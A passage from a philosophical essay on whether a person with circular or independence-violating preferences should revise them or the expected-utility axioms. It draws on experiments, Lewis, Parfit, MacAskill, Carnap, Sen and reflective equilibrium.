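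An online experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck gives some reason to doubt that people who change their choices to fit independence do so because they understand the argument for it. The experiment tested 500 people on the axiom and gave them a reasoning test whose questions had tempting wrong answers. People with below-average scores changed their choices to fit the axiom in 36 percent of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 17 percent. Those with above-average scores did the two about equally often, at 27 and 30 percent. If people changed their choices because they understood a good argument, one would expect the better reasoners to be at least as willing to do so. People who changed their choices also decided faster than people who dropped the axiom, in 28 seconds instead of 41. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that the faster group may have had a stronger preference for the axiom, but these people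 may also have been deferring to the rule. Nobody has reported a similar comparison for transitivity in these experiments.

Wanting to be consistent is not necessarily a bad motive, but it gives a reason to revise a preference only to people who have it. An experimenter who sees only the corrected choices cannot tell whether someone changed them to be consistent or because they came to think one of the preferences was wrong.

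### Small gambles and firm preferences

Nielsen and Rehbeck told participants in their experiment to think only about sums of money from $0 to $30, so the 83 percent who accepted transitivity accepted it for lotteries with prizes in that range. They may also believe that it applies to jobs and pains, but the experiment didn't test this. The usual arguments for circular preferences rely on options that differ in several ways, such as jobs that differ in rank and salary, or pains that differ in length and intensity. Money lotteries differ only in their prizes and the chances of winning them, and people who cycle among them may hardly care which one they get.

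One of the online subjects wrote that the choices that conflicted with the rule were "the ones that troubled me most to choose", and that they had switched them all to match the rule. This person used the axiom to settle choices they were already unsure about. The professor, by contrast, has a reason for each of his three preferences and is sure of all of them. He might still decide that one is an error, but he would have to give up a preference he was confident about, as Savage did.

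The retirement choices are closer to decisions that matter, because they concern how someone will live for decades. But the students were 21 on average, most were more than forty years from retirement, and they knew that no money depended on their answers.

Even if people reliably repaired cycles, the professor would have little guidance, because he also needs to know which preference to change. Nielsen and Rehbeck did not analyse how people changed their choices between lotteries, since they had picked the lotteries to produce violations. Benjamin and colleagues recorded complete rankings, and the modest agreement between the sessions suggests that some people ranked the plans differently the second time.

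The migraine sufferers Stuart Rachels talked to would make better subjects, because they know the pain they are judging and have strong feelings about it. To find out what they think of his cycle of headaches, an experimenter would have to take them through all nine, show them the loop, and ask which judgment, if any, they wanted to withdraw. Asking them again a month later would show whether they still agreed with any correction they had made.

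## What expected-utility theory can say about its own axioms

Experiments can show whether people correct their circular preferences, but not whether they should. Decision theorists offer expected-utility theory as a guide to what people should choose, and keeping or dropping an axiom seems to be such a choice. An agent who already satisfies the axioms can use the theory to decide, although the answer hardly depends on whether the axioms are right. The professor cannot do the calculation, because no utility function can represent circular preferences.

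### Rules that win by their own standard

Suppose an investor satisfies all the VNM axioms and wonders whether to go on maximising expected utility or to adopt some other rule. By her present standard, the value of a rule is the expected utility of following it. Assume that a rule affects the world only through the choices she makes by following it. If she may face decisions d₁, …, dₙ with probabilities q₁, …, qₙ, the value of a rule R is

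V(R) = q₁EU(R, d₁) + … + qₙEU(R, dₙ),

where EU(R, d) is the expected utility of the option that R picks in decision d. Her present rule always picks an option with the highest expected utility, so it makes every term as large as possible. No rival can have a higher total, and she can know this without looking at any of them.

For example, suppose someone must choose between a bet that pays 0 or 10 with equal chance and a sure 4. These figures are utilities, so they already reflect how she feels about larger and smaller amounts of money. She will take the bet if she maximises expected utility, but the sure 4 if she maximises the worst-case outcome.

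| Standard of judgement | Following expected utility (the bet) | Following the worst-case rule (the sure 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 5 | 4 |
| Worst case | 0 | 4 |

Each rule comes out best by its own standard, but the worst-case rule violates two of the axioms. It violates continuity because no gamble between 10 and 0 is better than the sure 4, however likely the 10 is. It violates independence because mixing a chance of 0 into both options gives them the same worst case, so the preference for the sure 4 disappears. If coming out best by its own standard were enough to justify a rule, that would justify both keeping these axioms and dropping them.

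David Lewis, in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), studied the same pattern in methods for forming beliefs from evidence. People can use such a method to estimate how accurate various methods are, including that one. Lewis calls a method immodest if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. He concludes that a method must be immodest to deserve trust, because anyone who trusted a method that rated a rival higher would have to switch to the rival. He also concludes that immodesty is not enough, and borrows the example of a crystal-gazer who looks into her ball to find out whether crystal-gazing is reliable and sees the answer "Yes".

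Lewis also found that this test can pick out a bad method. He applied it to a family of methods that differ in how cautiously they generalise, and proved that exactly one of them is immodest on any given sample, by a common measure of accuracy. But if everything in the sample is of one kind, the immodest method is the least cautious of all. Someone who used it after seeing a single red marble would be certain that the next one was red. Lewis took this as a reason to change the measure of accuracy or consider more methods, not to adopt that one. (In *Lewis on immodest inductive models*, Stephen Spielman argues that Lewis set up his equations wrongly.)

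Elga (2007), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, considers people whose rule is to always give some ground when someone they respect disagrees with them. The rule gives conflicting advice when the disagreement is about the rule itself. Elga compares these people to the editors of a consumer magazine who tell readers to buy only toaster X and to follow a rival magazine that recommends only toaster Y. Readers cannot do both, so editors who always rank their own magazine first are just being consistent. Elga concludes that any fundamental rule, meaning one that no other rule governs, must be dogmatic about its own correctness. If so, the investor's rule had to rank first by its own standard, and its doing so is no evidence for it.

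Some patterns of preference do fail the test. Before Savage corrected his answers to Allais's problem, he preferred gamble 4 to gamble 3, although he would have taken a certain $500,000 over ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. Suppose someone had told him whether the winning ticket was among the first eleven before he chose between the two gambles. If it was, he would have taken the $500,000, which, viewed in advance, amounts to choosing gamble 3. His earlier preferences therefore favored having someone else choose gamble 4 for him. So self-endorsement can count against a rule, though a resolute chooser would reply that Savage only had to decide on gamble 4 in advance and stick to it.

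### Rewards for changing the rule

The investor's calculation can come out differently if her rule affects the world other than through her choices. Suppose someone can tell which rule she follows, and gives her 3 units of utility for adopting the worst-case rule before she faces the bet. Switching is then worth 3 + 4 = 7 and keeping her rule is worth 5, so by her present standard she should switch. If she will face the same decision more than once, the worst-case rule gives her 1 unit less each time, so switching is better only if she will face it fewer than three times. If she plans to switch back after collecting the reward, she will by then be judging by the worst case, and her old rule will look worse.

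An agent can also have reason to violate transitivity. If an eccentric millionaire paid her $1 million to acquire a circular preference, she could expect to come out ahead even if the dean then took $20 from her.

Philosophers call a theory self-effacing if it recommends its own abandonment. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) examines one such theory, the self-interest theory, on which each person's rational aim is for their own life to go as well as possible. A man whose car has broken down in the desert promises the only passing driver a large reward for taking him home. He never does what he believes will be worse for himself, and he cannot lie convincingly. Once home, he would gain nothing by paying, so the driver can tell that he would not pay and leaves him there. He would have been better off as someone who keeps promises even when keeping them is worse for him. The self-interest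 theory therefore recommends becoming such a person. If that requires believing that it is rational to keep such promises, the theory recommends acquiring a belief that contradicts it.

Some people have taken such a recommendation as support for the other belief. Parfit answers that if the self-interest theory is true, the other belief is false, because the two are incompatible, and if the theory is false, its recommendations cannot support anything. The investor can reason in the same way. If rationality requires the axioms, the worst-case rule is wrong, however good its results. If it does not, a calculation that relies on the axioms cannot show that the rule is right. She has learned only that adopting the rule would be useful. Parfit adds that people cannot easily keep a belief if they remember acquiring it for such a reason. For example, a dying man who pays a hypnotist to convince him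 that he is healthy also has to forget having done so.

David Gauthier, by contrast, argued that since it is in our interests to be trustworthy, it is rational to act on that disposition, even when we know that keeping a particular promise will be worse for us. Parfit (2001) rejects that step, and his earlier book gives a counterexample based on Thomas Schelling's work. A robber threatens to kill a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him briefly insane, and begs the robber to go ahead. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee. It was rational for the man to take the drug, even though it made him act irrationally.

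Everyday life also rewards people for how they make decisions. In *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, a LessWrong discussion about human and artificial minds, one participant argued that agents who care about something are unlikely to make themselves stop caring, because the change would score badly by their present preferences. The post's author gave cases in which outside pressures complicate this. A ruler who chooses unpopular policies may lose power, and people can gain friends by adopting the ethics those friends want. Another participant replied that the VNM axioms do not assume that such incentives are absent. That is correct, but the proof that an expected-utility maximiser will always rate her own decision rule highest does assume they are absent.

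### The cycle among repairs

The professor cannot make the investor's calculation because he has no utility function, so no repair has an expected utility for him. His preferences are irrational by the theory's standard, but the theory cannot rank the ways of repairing them.

He could try to rank them by the preferences he has. Consider the three repairs that reverse a single preference:

| Repair | Preference he gives up | New order | Contract he takes |
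|---|---|---|---|
| A repair | C over A | A, B, C | A |
| B repair | A over B | B, C, A | B |
| C repair | B over C | C, A, B | C |

If the repairs differ, for him, only in which contract he ends up with, then choosing between the A repair and the B repair amounts to choosing between A and B, so he prefers the A repair. By the same reasoning, he prefers the B repair to the C repair and the C repair to the A repair, so his preferences among the repairs are circular too.

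Comparing ways of choosing a repair does not help, because they will form another cycle if they too differ only in the contract they lead to. A small difference in price does not help either. If a hypnotist charged $20 for the A repair and nothing for the B repair, the professor would still prefer the A repair, since he prefers A− to B. Hindsight also does not help, because after any of the repairs he would rank the contract he took first and so think he had chosen the right one.

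The results are not even a reason to repair the cycle rather than keep it. If he keeps it and signs contract A anyway, he gets the same contract as he would after the A repair.

To escape, he needs the repairs to differ in some other way that matters to him. He may want to give up his weakest preference, or the one he is least confident of. Or he may expect further choices. Suppose the dean will offer him a randomly chosen pair of contracts instead of all three. Between A and B, he would make the same choice under the A repair as under the C repair. Between B and C, he would choose B under the A repair and C under the C repair, and he now prefers B by 2. Between C and A, he would choose A under the A repair and C under the C repair, and he now prefers C by 1. If he weighs the 2 against the 1, the A repair is better. The same method puts the A repair ahead of the B repair, by 3 against 1,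 and the C repair ahead of the B repair, by 3 against 2. This ranking has no cycle, and it is the same one he would get by ranking the repairs by how little total preference strength they reverse.

But he gets this ranking only by comparing the repairs one offer at a time and adding up the strengths. Fishburn's theory uses the same strengths but considers only the overall chance of each contract. The A repair gives him a 2/3 chance of A and a 1/3 chance of B, while the C repair gives him a 2/3 chance of C and a 1/3 chance of A. By Fishburn's formula, he prefers the C repair to the A repair by 1/3, the A repair to the B repair by 4/3, and the B repair to the C repair by 1/3, so his preferences are circular again. To rank the repairs, he therefore needs a view on how to combine the offers as well as knowledge of which ones to expect.

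He could instead draw a repair at random, using the probabilities from his maximal lottery: 1/3 for the A repair, 1/6 for the B repair and 1/2 for the C repair. Unlike a contract drawn directly, the contract he gets this way will rank first in his new order, so he will not want to swap it. But he would be relying on Fishburn's theory, a rival to expected-utility theory, to decide how to satisfy the expected-utility axioms.

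### Assigning probabilities to decision theories

Someone who doubts an axiom without rejecting it might treat the doubt like any other uncertainty. MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, explores the idea that decision theory should take into account uncertainty about which decision theory is correct. In the simplest version, people assign a probability to each theory T₁, …, Tₙ and choose the option X with the highest value of

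P(T₁)V₁(X) + … + P(Tₙ)Vₙ(X),

where V₁(X) is the value of X according to T₁, and so on.

Suppose the investor is 60 percent confident in expected utility and 40 percent confident in the worst-case rule. The bet is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3, and the sure option is worth 4 under both theories, so she takes the sure option. She would have to be more than 80 percent confident in expected utility to take the bet.

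MacAskill applies the idea to a dispute between causal decision theory, which recommends the act likely to bring about the best results, and evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news. In one case, you can take a closed box, with or without a stick of gum. A reliable predictor has put a cure for a million people in the box, but only if she predicted that you would leave the gum. Taking the gum cannot change what is in the box, so causal decision theorists recommend taking both. But it would be strong evidence that the box is empty, so evidential decision theorists recommend leaving the gum. Leaving it loses only a stick of gum by the causal theory, while taking it loses a million lives by the evidential theory, so even slight confidence in the evidential theory makes leaving the gum the better choice. *The evidentialist's wager* (MacAskill et al., 2021)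 likewise recommends hedging towards the theory with much higher stakes, if one's confidence in the two theories is not very different.

Both of these theories recommend maximising an expected value, and they differ only in which probabilities they use. Theories that reject transitivity are harder to include, because the formula needs a number for every option, on a scale that all the theories share. The investor's two theories share a scale because they assign the same values to sure things. A theory that accepts the professor's cycle cannot assign his three contracts numbers that match his preferences. Even if he has only 1 percent confidence in that theory, its term is missing from the sum, so the sum has no value. He could say that the theory permits all three contracts and leave it out, but he would be left with expected-utility theory, which has no figures for his contracts either.

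The formula also takes a side in the dispute it is supposed to settle, because it is an expected value with theories in place of outcomes. Someone drawn to the worst-case rule could apply that rule to the theories instead, and someone else could simply follow the theory they think most probable. The investor's choice depends on which method she uses:

| Method | 60 percent confident in expected utility | 99 percent confident |
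|---|---|---|
| Expected value across theories | Sure option (4 against 3) | Bet (4.95 against 4) |
| Most probable theory | Bet | Bet |
| Worst value across theories | Sure option (4 against 0) | Sure option (4 against 0) |

### The regress

If the investor is unsure which method to use, she can assign probabilities to the methods. But then she needs another method to combine those, and she may be unsure about that one too. Andrew Sepielli calls this the "Guidance Regress Problem" in *Should you look before you leap* (The Philosophers' Magazine). An adviser who offers one rule for handling uncertainty about rules, and another for uncertainty about that rule, may give conflicting advice.

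Sometimes the regress is harmless because every method she takes seriously recommends the same option. Even when the methods disagree, the values they assign may get closer together at each level. Suppose that at every level she gives equal probability to two methods. One values an option at its expected value, and the other, more cautious, values it halfway between its expected value and its worst case. At level 1 she applies both methods to the bet. At level 2 she applies both to the two values from level 1, treating them as equally likely, and she does the same at each later level.

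| Level | Value of the bet by the expected-value rule | Value of the bet by the cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 3.125 |
| 3 | 3.4375 | 3.28125 |

The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size at each level, and both figures approach 3⅓. This is a fixed point, because two figures of 3⅓ would stay the same at the next level. The sure option is better because it is worth 4. She knows this by level 2, where both figures for the bet are below 4, even though she is never certain of either rule. If the sure option were worth exactly 3⅓, the two options would be equally good, but she could discover this only by working out the limit.

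The figures always converge if she uses the same finite set of rules at every level and each rule meets three conditions. It must assign a value to every option, slight changes in the figures must change that value only slightly, and whenever the figures from the level below differ, the value must lie strictly between the lowest and the highest of them.

The worst-case rule always gives the lowest figure. Suppose the investor gives it 1 percent probability at every level and the expected-value rule 99 percent. By the expected-value rule, the bet is worth 5 at level 1, 4.95 at level 2 and about 4.90 at level 3. From level 24 on, it is worth less than 4, and in the limit it is worth nothing, so the worst-case rule determines her decision even though she almost completely rejects it. If she also gives some probability to a best-case rule, the figures never converge, because at every level one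 rule values the bet at 0 and another values it at 10.

The investor can therefore proceed without being certain of any particular rule, but only by relying on conditions that someone who favours the worst-case rule would reject. The professor would have to concede even more, because the method gives each option a single number. To use it to find out whether his cycle is acceptable, he would first have to value the contracts in a way that rules the cycle out.

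## Judging the axioms by standards outside the theory

The professor cannot use expected-utility theory to decide whether to accept its axioms, so he must judge them in some other way. His difficulty illustrates the general thesis that people can assess a normative framework (a set of rules about what to choose, do or believe) only by standards from outside it.

The thesis is too strong as stated, because a framework can fail by its own standards. Savage's first answers to Allais's problem, for example, gave him a reason to have someone else choose for him. A more careful thesis would be only that nobody can justify a framework to someone who doubts it by relying solely on that framework's standards. The standards that do justify it may lead to the same choices, but the doubter must have a reason to accept them that doesn't depend on the framework.

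### Questions inside and outside a framework

In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap distinguished questions asked within a framework from questions about the framework itself. "Is there a prime number greater than a hundred?" is an internal question, and the rules of arithmetic settle it. Whether numbers exist at all, apart from those rules, is an external question. Carnap thought that external questions of this kind have no true or false answer. In his view, people can only decide whether to use a language that includes numbers, based on how efficient, fruitful and simple the language is, which are all matters of degree. If talking about physical objects works well, that is a reason to keep doing so, but it is not evidence that they are real in some further sense.

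The distinction seems to fit the professor's case. "If I prefer A to B and B to C, may I prefer C to A?" is an internal question for anyone who accepts transitivity, and the answer is no. Whether to accept transitivity is an external question, which the internal answer does not help with. Many philosophers think that W. V. Quine refuted Carnap's distinction, but *Carnap's internal and external questions* (Bird, 2003) argues that Quine's criticisms leave its main points untouched. The professor needs only the point that a rule cannot settle whether to adopt it, which Quine's objections do not threaten.

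But Carnap was writing about languages, and a new language changes what people's words mean without changing the facts. Eklund's *Carnap, Language Pluralism, and Rationality* gives the example of people who use "leg" to cover tails as well. They can truthfully say "dogs have five legs", but dogs have no more legs than before. Similarly, the professor could start using "rational" to cover circular preferences and then truthfully call himself rational, but he still wouldn't know whether to change one of his preferences.

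Eklund also raises a harder puzzle, in which there are objective facts about what is rational and equally objective facts about what is "schmational", a similar notion with different requirements. If the VNM axioms define rationality and Fishburn's theory defines schmationality, the professor's preferences may be irrational but schmational. He ought to be rational, but he also "schmought" to be schmational, so he still does not know which notion to act on. One could deny that any rival notion deserves to guide choice, but that would require an argument about what makes a notion fit to do so, and the definitions do not contain one.

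There is another difference between norms and languages. People who choose a language on practical grounds can rely on their norms of choice, but the professor is trying to choose those norms. Steinberger (2014), in *How tolerant can you be?*, finds a similar problem in Carnap's own view, since even the choice of a language can be better or worse suited to a person's goals, and some norm has to say which. He first tries expected utility. On this approach, people score each framework from 0 to 1 on criteria such as simplicity, weight the scores by importance and add them up. (They also allow for uncertainty about what the world is like.) The professor could compare two decision theories in this way, with scores such as these:

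| | Simplicity | Fit with his preferences | Total with equal weights | Total with 70 percent on fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Fishburn's theory | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

The winner depends on the weights, which he has to supply himself. The method also assumes transitivity, because it gives each option a single number. If he instead compared three theories in pairs and preferred whichever won on more criteria, his preferences could be circular, as May's students' preferences among potential spouses were. Steinberger does not think expected utility has a special claim to this role, since people could also choose frameworks by a worst-case rule.

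Physicists can test a language by whether it helps them make accurate predictions. A rule of choice has no comparable test that is independent of what people want, so anyone assessing one has to consider those people's aims.

### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen went further. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he argued that the idea that choices can be consistent or inconsistent by themselves is confused, and that to tell which they are, one has to refer to something else, such as objectives, values or norms.

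Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, quote Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest. When the basket holds only one apple, y, she takes nothing. When it also holds a second apple, z, she takes y. These choices violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, also called property α, under which removing an option that someone rejected should not change their choice. Yet her choices are not odd, because she is too polite to take the last apple. Unlike two statements, two choices conflict only given some view of what the chooser is trying to do.

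The professor violates the same condition if he acts on his cycle. Suppose he takes A when all three contracts are on the desk. By property α, he should also take A when only A and C are on the desk, but he takes C. The same problem arises if he takes B or C from the three. Sen's argument therefore applies to circular preferences as well as to polite guests. *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?* (Sen 2012) also lists independence among the conditions it questions, along with the sure-thing principle, which Savage used to correct his answers to Allais.

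In *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, Baccelli (2013) separates Sen's claim that every formal condition of consistency has exceptions from his claim that such a condition has authority only given some assumptions about what the chooser prefers. Baccelli doubts the first claim because he thinks most of Sen's examples turn out not to be exceptions when examined closely.

For example, a man accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would rather stay at home if the acquaintance offered him a choice of tea or cocaine. He seems to violate property α by turning down the tea only when there is another option. But the offer of cocaine has told him something about his host. Once he knows it, he will turn down the tea even if the cocaine is no longer available. Baccelli argues that a test of consistency should use what people would choose after learning everything the various menus can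 teach them. (This assumes that all the menus come from the same host. If they describe different possible evenings, the man has good reason to treat them differently.)

Another of Baccelli's examples is a guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. If the slices are numbered from smallest to largest, she takes slice 1 when there are two slices, slice 2 when there are three, and slice 3 when there are four. These choices violate property α, because she takes slice 2 from three slices but not from two. If the options are instead described as "the largest slice", "the second largest" and so on, she makes the same choice every time and satisfies α. Baccelli does not consider this redescription a trick, because it matches how the guest thinks about the cake.

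He then imagines that each of these people has a twin who makes the same choices for no such reason. The polite guest's choices are coherent, but the same choices are incoherent for a twin who cares nothing for manners and only wants to eat. What people want therefore helps determine even what their options are. Baccelli can defend property α against Sen's exceptions only by strengthening Sen's other claim, that one cannot apply the condition without knowing something about the chooser's preferences.

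### Building norms into the conditions

Bossert and Suzumura respond to Sen by changing the formal theory. They add a list of choices that a norm forbids, each entry pairing a set of options with one that the person may not take from it. A person's choices are then consistent if some preference relation always ranks the chosen option best among those the norm permits. For the dinner guest, the list has one entry, which forbids taking y when it is the only apple in the basket, so she can only choose "nothing". With two apples, the norm permits every option, and she takes the apple she likes best. The ranking y, z, nothing fits both choices. If the list is empty, the new theory reduces to the old one.

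The same method would make the professor's choices consistent. If a norm forbids him to take A when the only alternative is C, he must take C, and the ranking A, B, C explains all his choices. He might have promised his family never to give up $1,000 a year for a title. But if he has made no such promise and accepts no similar norm, adding one to the account of his choices would only hide the cycle in his preferences.

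Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, make two objections. One is that people sometimes break norms they care about. Someone who loves mangoes and has not eaten one for five years may take the last mango, though they would leave the last pear. The more important objection is that nobody can write the list without knowing which norms the person accepts. The new theory therefore does not answer Sen, because it relies on the information he said was necessary. Bhattacharyya and colleagues add that transitivity also relies on such information, since, as with Maurice, one first has to decide what the options are.

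This is a good reply to the claim that a list of choices is enough to show inconsistency. But it does not show that transitivity is a mistaken requirement once the options include everything that matters to the agent. The professor's contracts are stipulated to include everything that matters to him, so he cannot excuse his cycle the way the polite guest can excuse her choices. He can still ask why someone with his concerns about rank and salary should have transitive preferences, and Sen's argument suggests looking for the answer in those concerns.

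### Rebuilding the ship at sea

The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people who revise their beliefs to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea. They can replace any plank, but they have to stand on other planks while they do it. In the 1950s, Nelson Goodman argued similarly that people justify a logical rule by showing that it fits the inferences they accept, and justify an inference by showing that it fits the rules they accept. When a rule and an inference clash, they give up the one they are less willing to keep. John Rawls applied this method to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called its goal reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles and particular judgements fit together.

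On this picture, the professor revises his axioms and preferences together, always from his own point of view. This is compatible with the thesis that he needs standards from outside the framework, because a standard can be outside the axioms and still be one he accepts. If he asks whether transitivity fits his reasons for caring about rank, for example, he is using a standard of his own that none of the four axioms supplies. The careful version of the thesis requires no more than this. His sense that transitivity is obviously right can count too, because it is his own judgement and not a consequence of the theory.

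Steinberger reaches a similar position by trying to stop the regress in which every choice of framework needs another framework to guide it. He suggests that people start provisionally with the norms they already use for such choices and revise them when they see how to improve them. He accepts that someone might start with norms so bad that revision wouldn't help, like a person who grows up among flat-earthers. He replies on Carnap's behalf that science is already fairly successful and that Carnap's project starts from there. The professor can say something similar about his own habits of choice, but less confidently, because he can judge their success only by his own preferences.

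Reflective equilibrium also doesn't guarantee that the cycle will disappear. The professor is out of equilibrium only because he also accepts a ban on cycles, and he can reach equilibrium by giving up either a preference or the ban.

### What would count in the case of the contracts

Several discoveries would support repairing his preferences:

- When he pictures an ordinary week in each job, one of the preferences fades. He may find, for example, that full and associate professors spend their days in the same way.
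- He cannot find anything that $1,000 would do for him that he should not already have counted when he dismissed the two differences of $500.
- He wants to be able to defend the contract he signs against each of the others, and no contract will let him do this while he has the cycle.
- He is surer of transitivity than he is of one particular preference.

Other discoveries would support revising transitivity:

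- All three preferences survive when he considers them together, knowing that they form a loop.
- He can explain why the size of a difference in salary matters to him in its own right.
- He finds the same pattern in judgements where he has nothing to gain, such as which of Rachels's headaches would be worse for a stranger.
- He has another rule for choosing from all three contracts, and can accept what it implies elsewhere.

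The salary explanation is harder to give than it looks. Suppose he says that an extra $1,000 would let him rent a house, while $500 makes no real difference. He can afford the house at $6,000 but not at $5,000. If he can afford it at $5,500, the step from A to B gets him the house, and if he can't, the step from B to C does. One of the $500 differences therefore matters as much as the $1,000 difference, and he was wrong to dismiss it. To justify the cycle, he would have to object to large sacrifices of salary regardless of what the money would buy.

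He has no reason to repair his preferences merely because they lack a utility function, or to keep them merely because one of Fishburn's functions might fit them. Either fact matters only if he wants something that one of the models makes possible, such as a simple way to plan ahead.

### Embarrassment and endorsement

The economist Itzhak Gilboa leaves the verdict to the chooser. He counts a choice as irrational if the chooser is embarrassed by it once someone has explained what is wrong with it. Savage's first answers to Allais probably fail this test, since he called one of them an error. If Allais still felt comfortable with the same answers after hearing Savage's explanation, they were rational for him. By this test, an axiom is useful as advice to the extent that people are embarrassed to learn they have violated it.

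Gilboa's test avoids pointless criticism, because calling people irrational does little good if they understand the charge and are content to carry on. But embarrassment depends on more than the choice. Someone who cannot follow the explanation will not be embarrassed and so counts as rational, while a shy person may be embarrassed by a harmless inconsistency. The professor might be embarrassed by his cycle when a decision theorist explains it to him, and also by the repair when a friend points out that he has given up a job he wanted to satisfy an axiom. In the experiments that showed people their own violations, some corrected them and others did not, so under this test the same cycle could be irrational for one person and rational for another. The test therefore shows a person's attitude to an axiom but leaves open whether the person ought to be embarrassed.

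Some writers use reflective equilibrium to argue that experiments should change decision theory. If principles have to fit people's judgements, and people regularly violate the principles, then perhaps the principles are wrong. The philosopher Georg Brun argues that this does not follow, because experimental results can conflict with decision theory only if the theory includes an account of how to apply its formulas to real choices. Without one, nobody can say whether the dinner guest violates the theory. He also thinks that people who appeal to reflective equilibrium often have different versions of it in mind. Even if some version justifies decision theory, one still needs substantive claims about rationality, preferences and beliefs to argue that the theory should change.

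One such claim would be that people's choices express their considered judgements about how to choose, which is often doubtful. Rawls excluded judgements that people make when they are upset or hesitant, or when they stand to gain from the answer, and a quick choice between two lotteries may be no more considered. Most of the people whom Tversky interviewed about their circular choices thought that choices should be transitive. If reflective equilibrium has to fit what they thought as well as what they chose, their cycles are a reason to re-examine both their choices and their belief in transitivity, but not yet a reason to revise the axiom.

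Achmiz's testimony is better evidence, because he has thought about his violations. He says that he concluded on reflection that his preferences violate independence and continuity, that he has held this view for years, and that he endorses the preferences. One reply was that a closer look would reveal either consistent underlying values or consequences of the inconsistency that he could not accept. Another was that, in practice, reflective equilibrium always produces a single consistent set of preferences. On this view, reflection only makes people's descriptions of their preferences more accurate, as when someone who says that killing is never acceptable then makes an exception for self-defence.

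Achmiz asked how much reflection would be enough. If every violation that survives only shows that the person has not reflected for long enough, no example could ever count against the axioms, so he is right to reject that reply. Nor does equilibrium require his preferences to satisfy the axioms, unless he also believes that they should. But the fact that a preference has lasted for years does not show that it has survived a serious test. Achmiz also imagined telling a critic that he would not budge, whatever reasoning the critic produced. A preference that no reasoning could change would survive bad reasoning and good reasoning alike. His testimony carries more weight if he can say which arguments he has considered and what would have changed his mind. (It offers the professor no support in any case, since Achmiz accepts transitivity.)

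### Coherence without objective values

People who believe in objective values can easily explain why their judgements should fit together. They treat their intuitions as evidence about a single truth, as measurements are evidence about a physical law, and the truth cannot contradict itself. Carlsmith asks why people who deny that such values exist should bother making their judgements consistent. If they are free to want whatever they want, they could do what seems best in each case without checking whether their choices fit together.

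His main example is a cycle over possible populations. Many people accept that improving everyone's life and adding some extra people whose lives are worth living makes the world better. They also accept that sharing well-being more equally within a fixed population, while raising the total, makes the world better. Repeating these steps leads from a small, blissful population to an enormous one whose members are barely happy. Most people prefer the blissful world, so their preferences form a loop. Faced with such arguments, the writer Scott Alexander said that he would just keep the blissful world and stop following the principles.

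One answer is that some people happen to want their values to be consistent. Carlsmith finds this too weak, because a taste for consistency would be one preference among many, like a taste for collecting stamps, and people would have to weigh it against the others. The professor might care less about consistency than about his rank. It would be odd to give up something as important as the blissful world just to be consistent.

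Carlsmith also does not think that avoiding money pumps is enough reason to give up a preference, since losing the preference may be worse for a person than making a few bad trades. He adds that it is hard to say what the person would gain, because people usually judge a strategy by how well it serves their values, and repairing a cycle changes those values.

A third answer is that inconsistent decisions cannot all be carried out, which is true for some kinds of inconsistency. Someone who decides both to buy a suit and not to buy it cannot do both, whatever they think about objective values and however little they care about being consistent. But Carlsmith points out that circular preferences do not have this problem. A person can choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and still do something when all three are available.

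A cycle does lead to an impossible plan when it is combined with certain other principles. Carlsmith gives an example with fruit. Suppose someone prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. They can choose between two lotteries:

- Lottery 1: an even chance of apples or pears
- Lottery 2: an even chance of oranges or grapes

Apples are better than oranges, and pears are better than grapes, so lottery 1 seems better. But grapes are better than apples, and oranges are better than pears, so lottery 2 seems better as well. Both conclusions rely on the principle that one lottery is better than another if each of its equally likely prizes can be matched with a worse prize in the other. Anyone who has these circular preferences and always follows this principle is committed to choosing each lottery over the other, which nobody can do. Fishburn's theory avoids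 the contradiction by giving up the principle.

People who deny objective values therefore have a reason to care about some kinds of coherence, because they still have to decide what to do and cannot carry out every combination of principles. But they could give up the matching principle instead of the cycle. Believing in objective values would not settle the matter either. Rachels argues that "worse than" itself can form a loop, and if he is right, a correct report of the objective facts about his nine headaches will contain a cycle.
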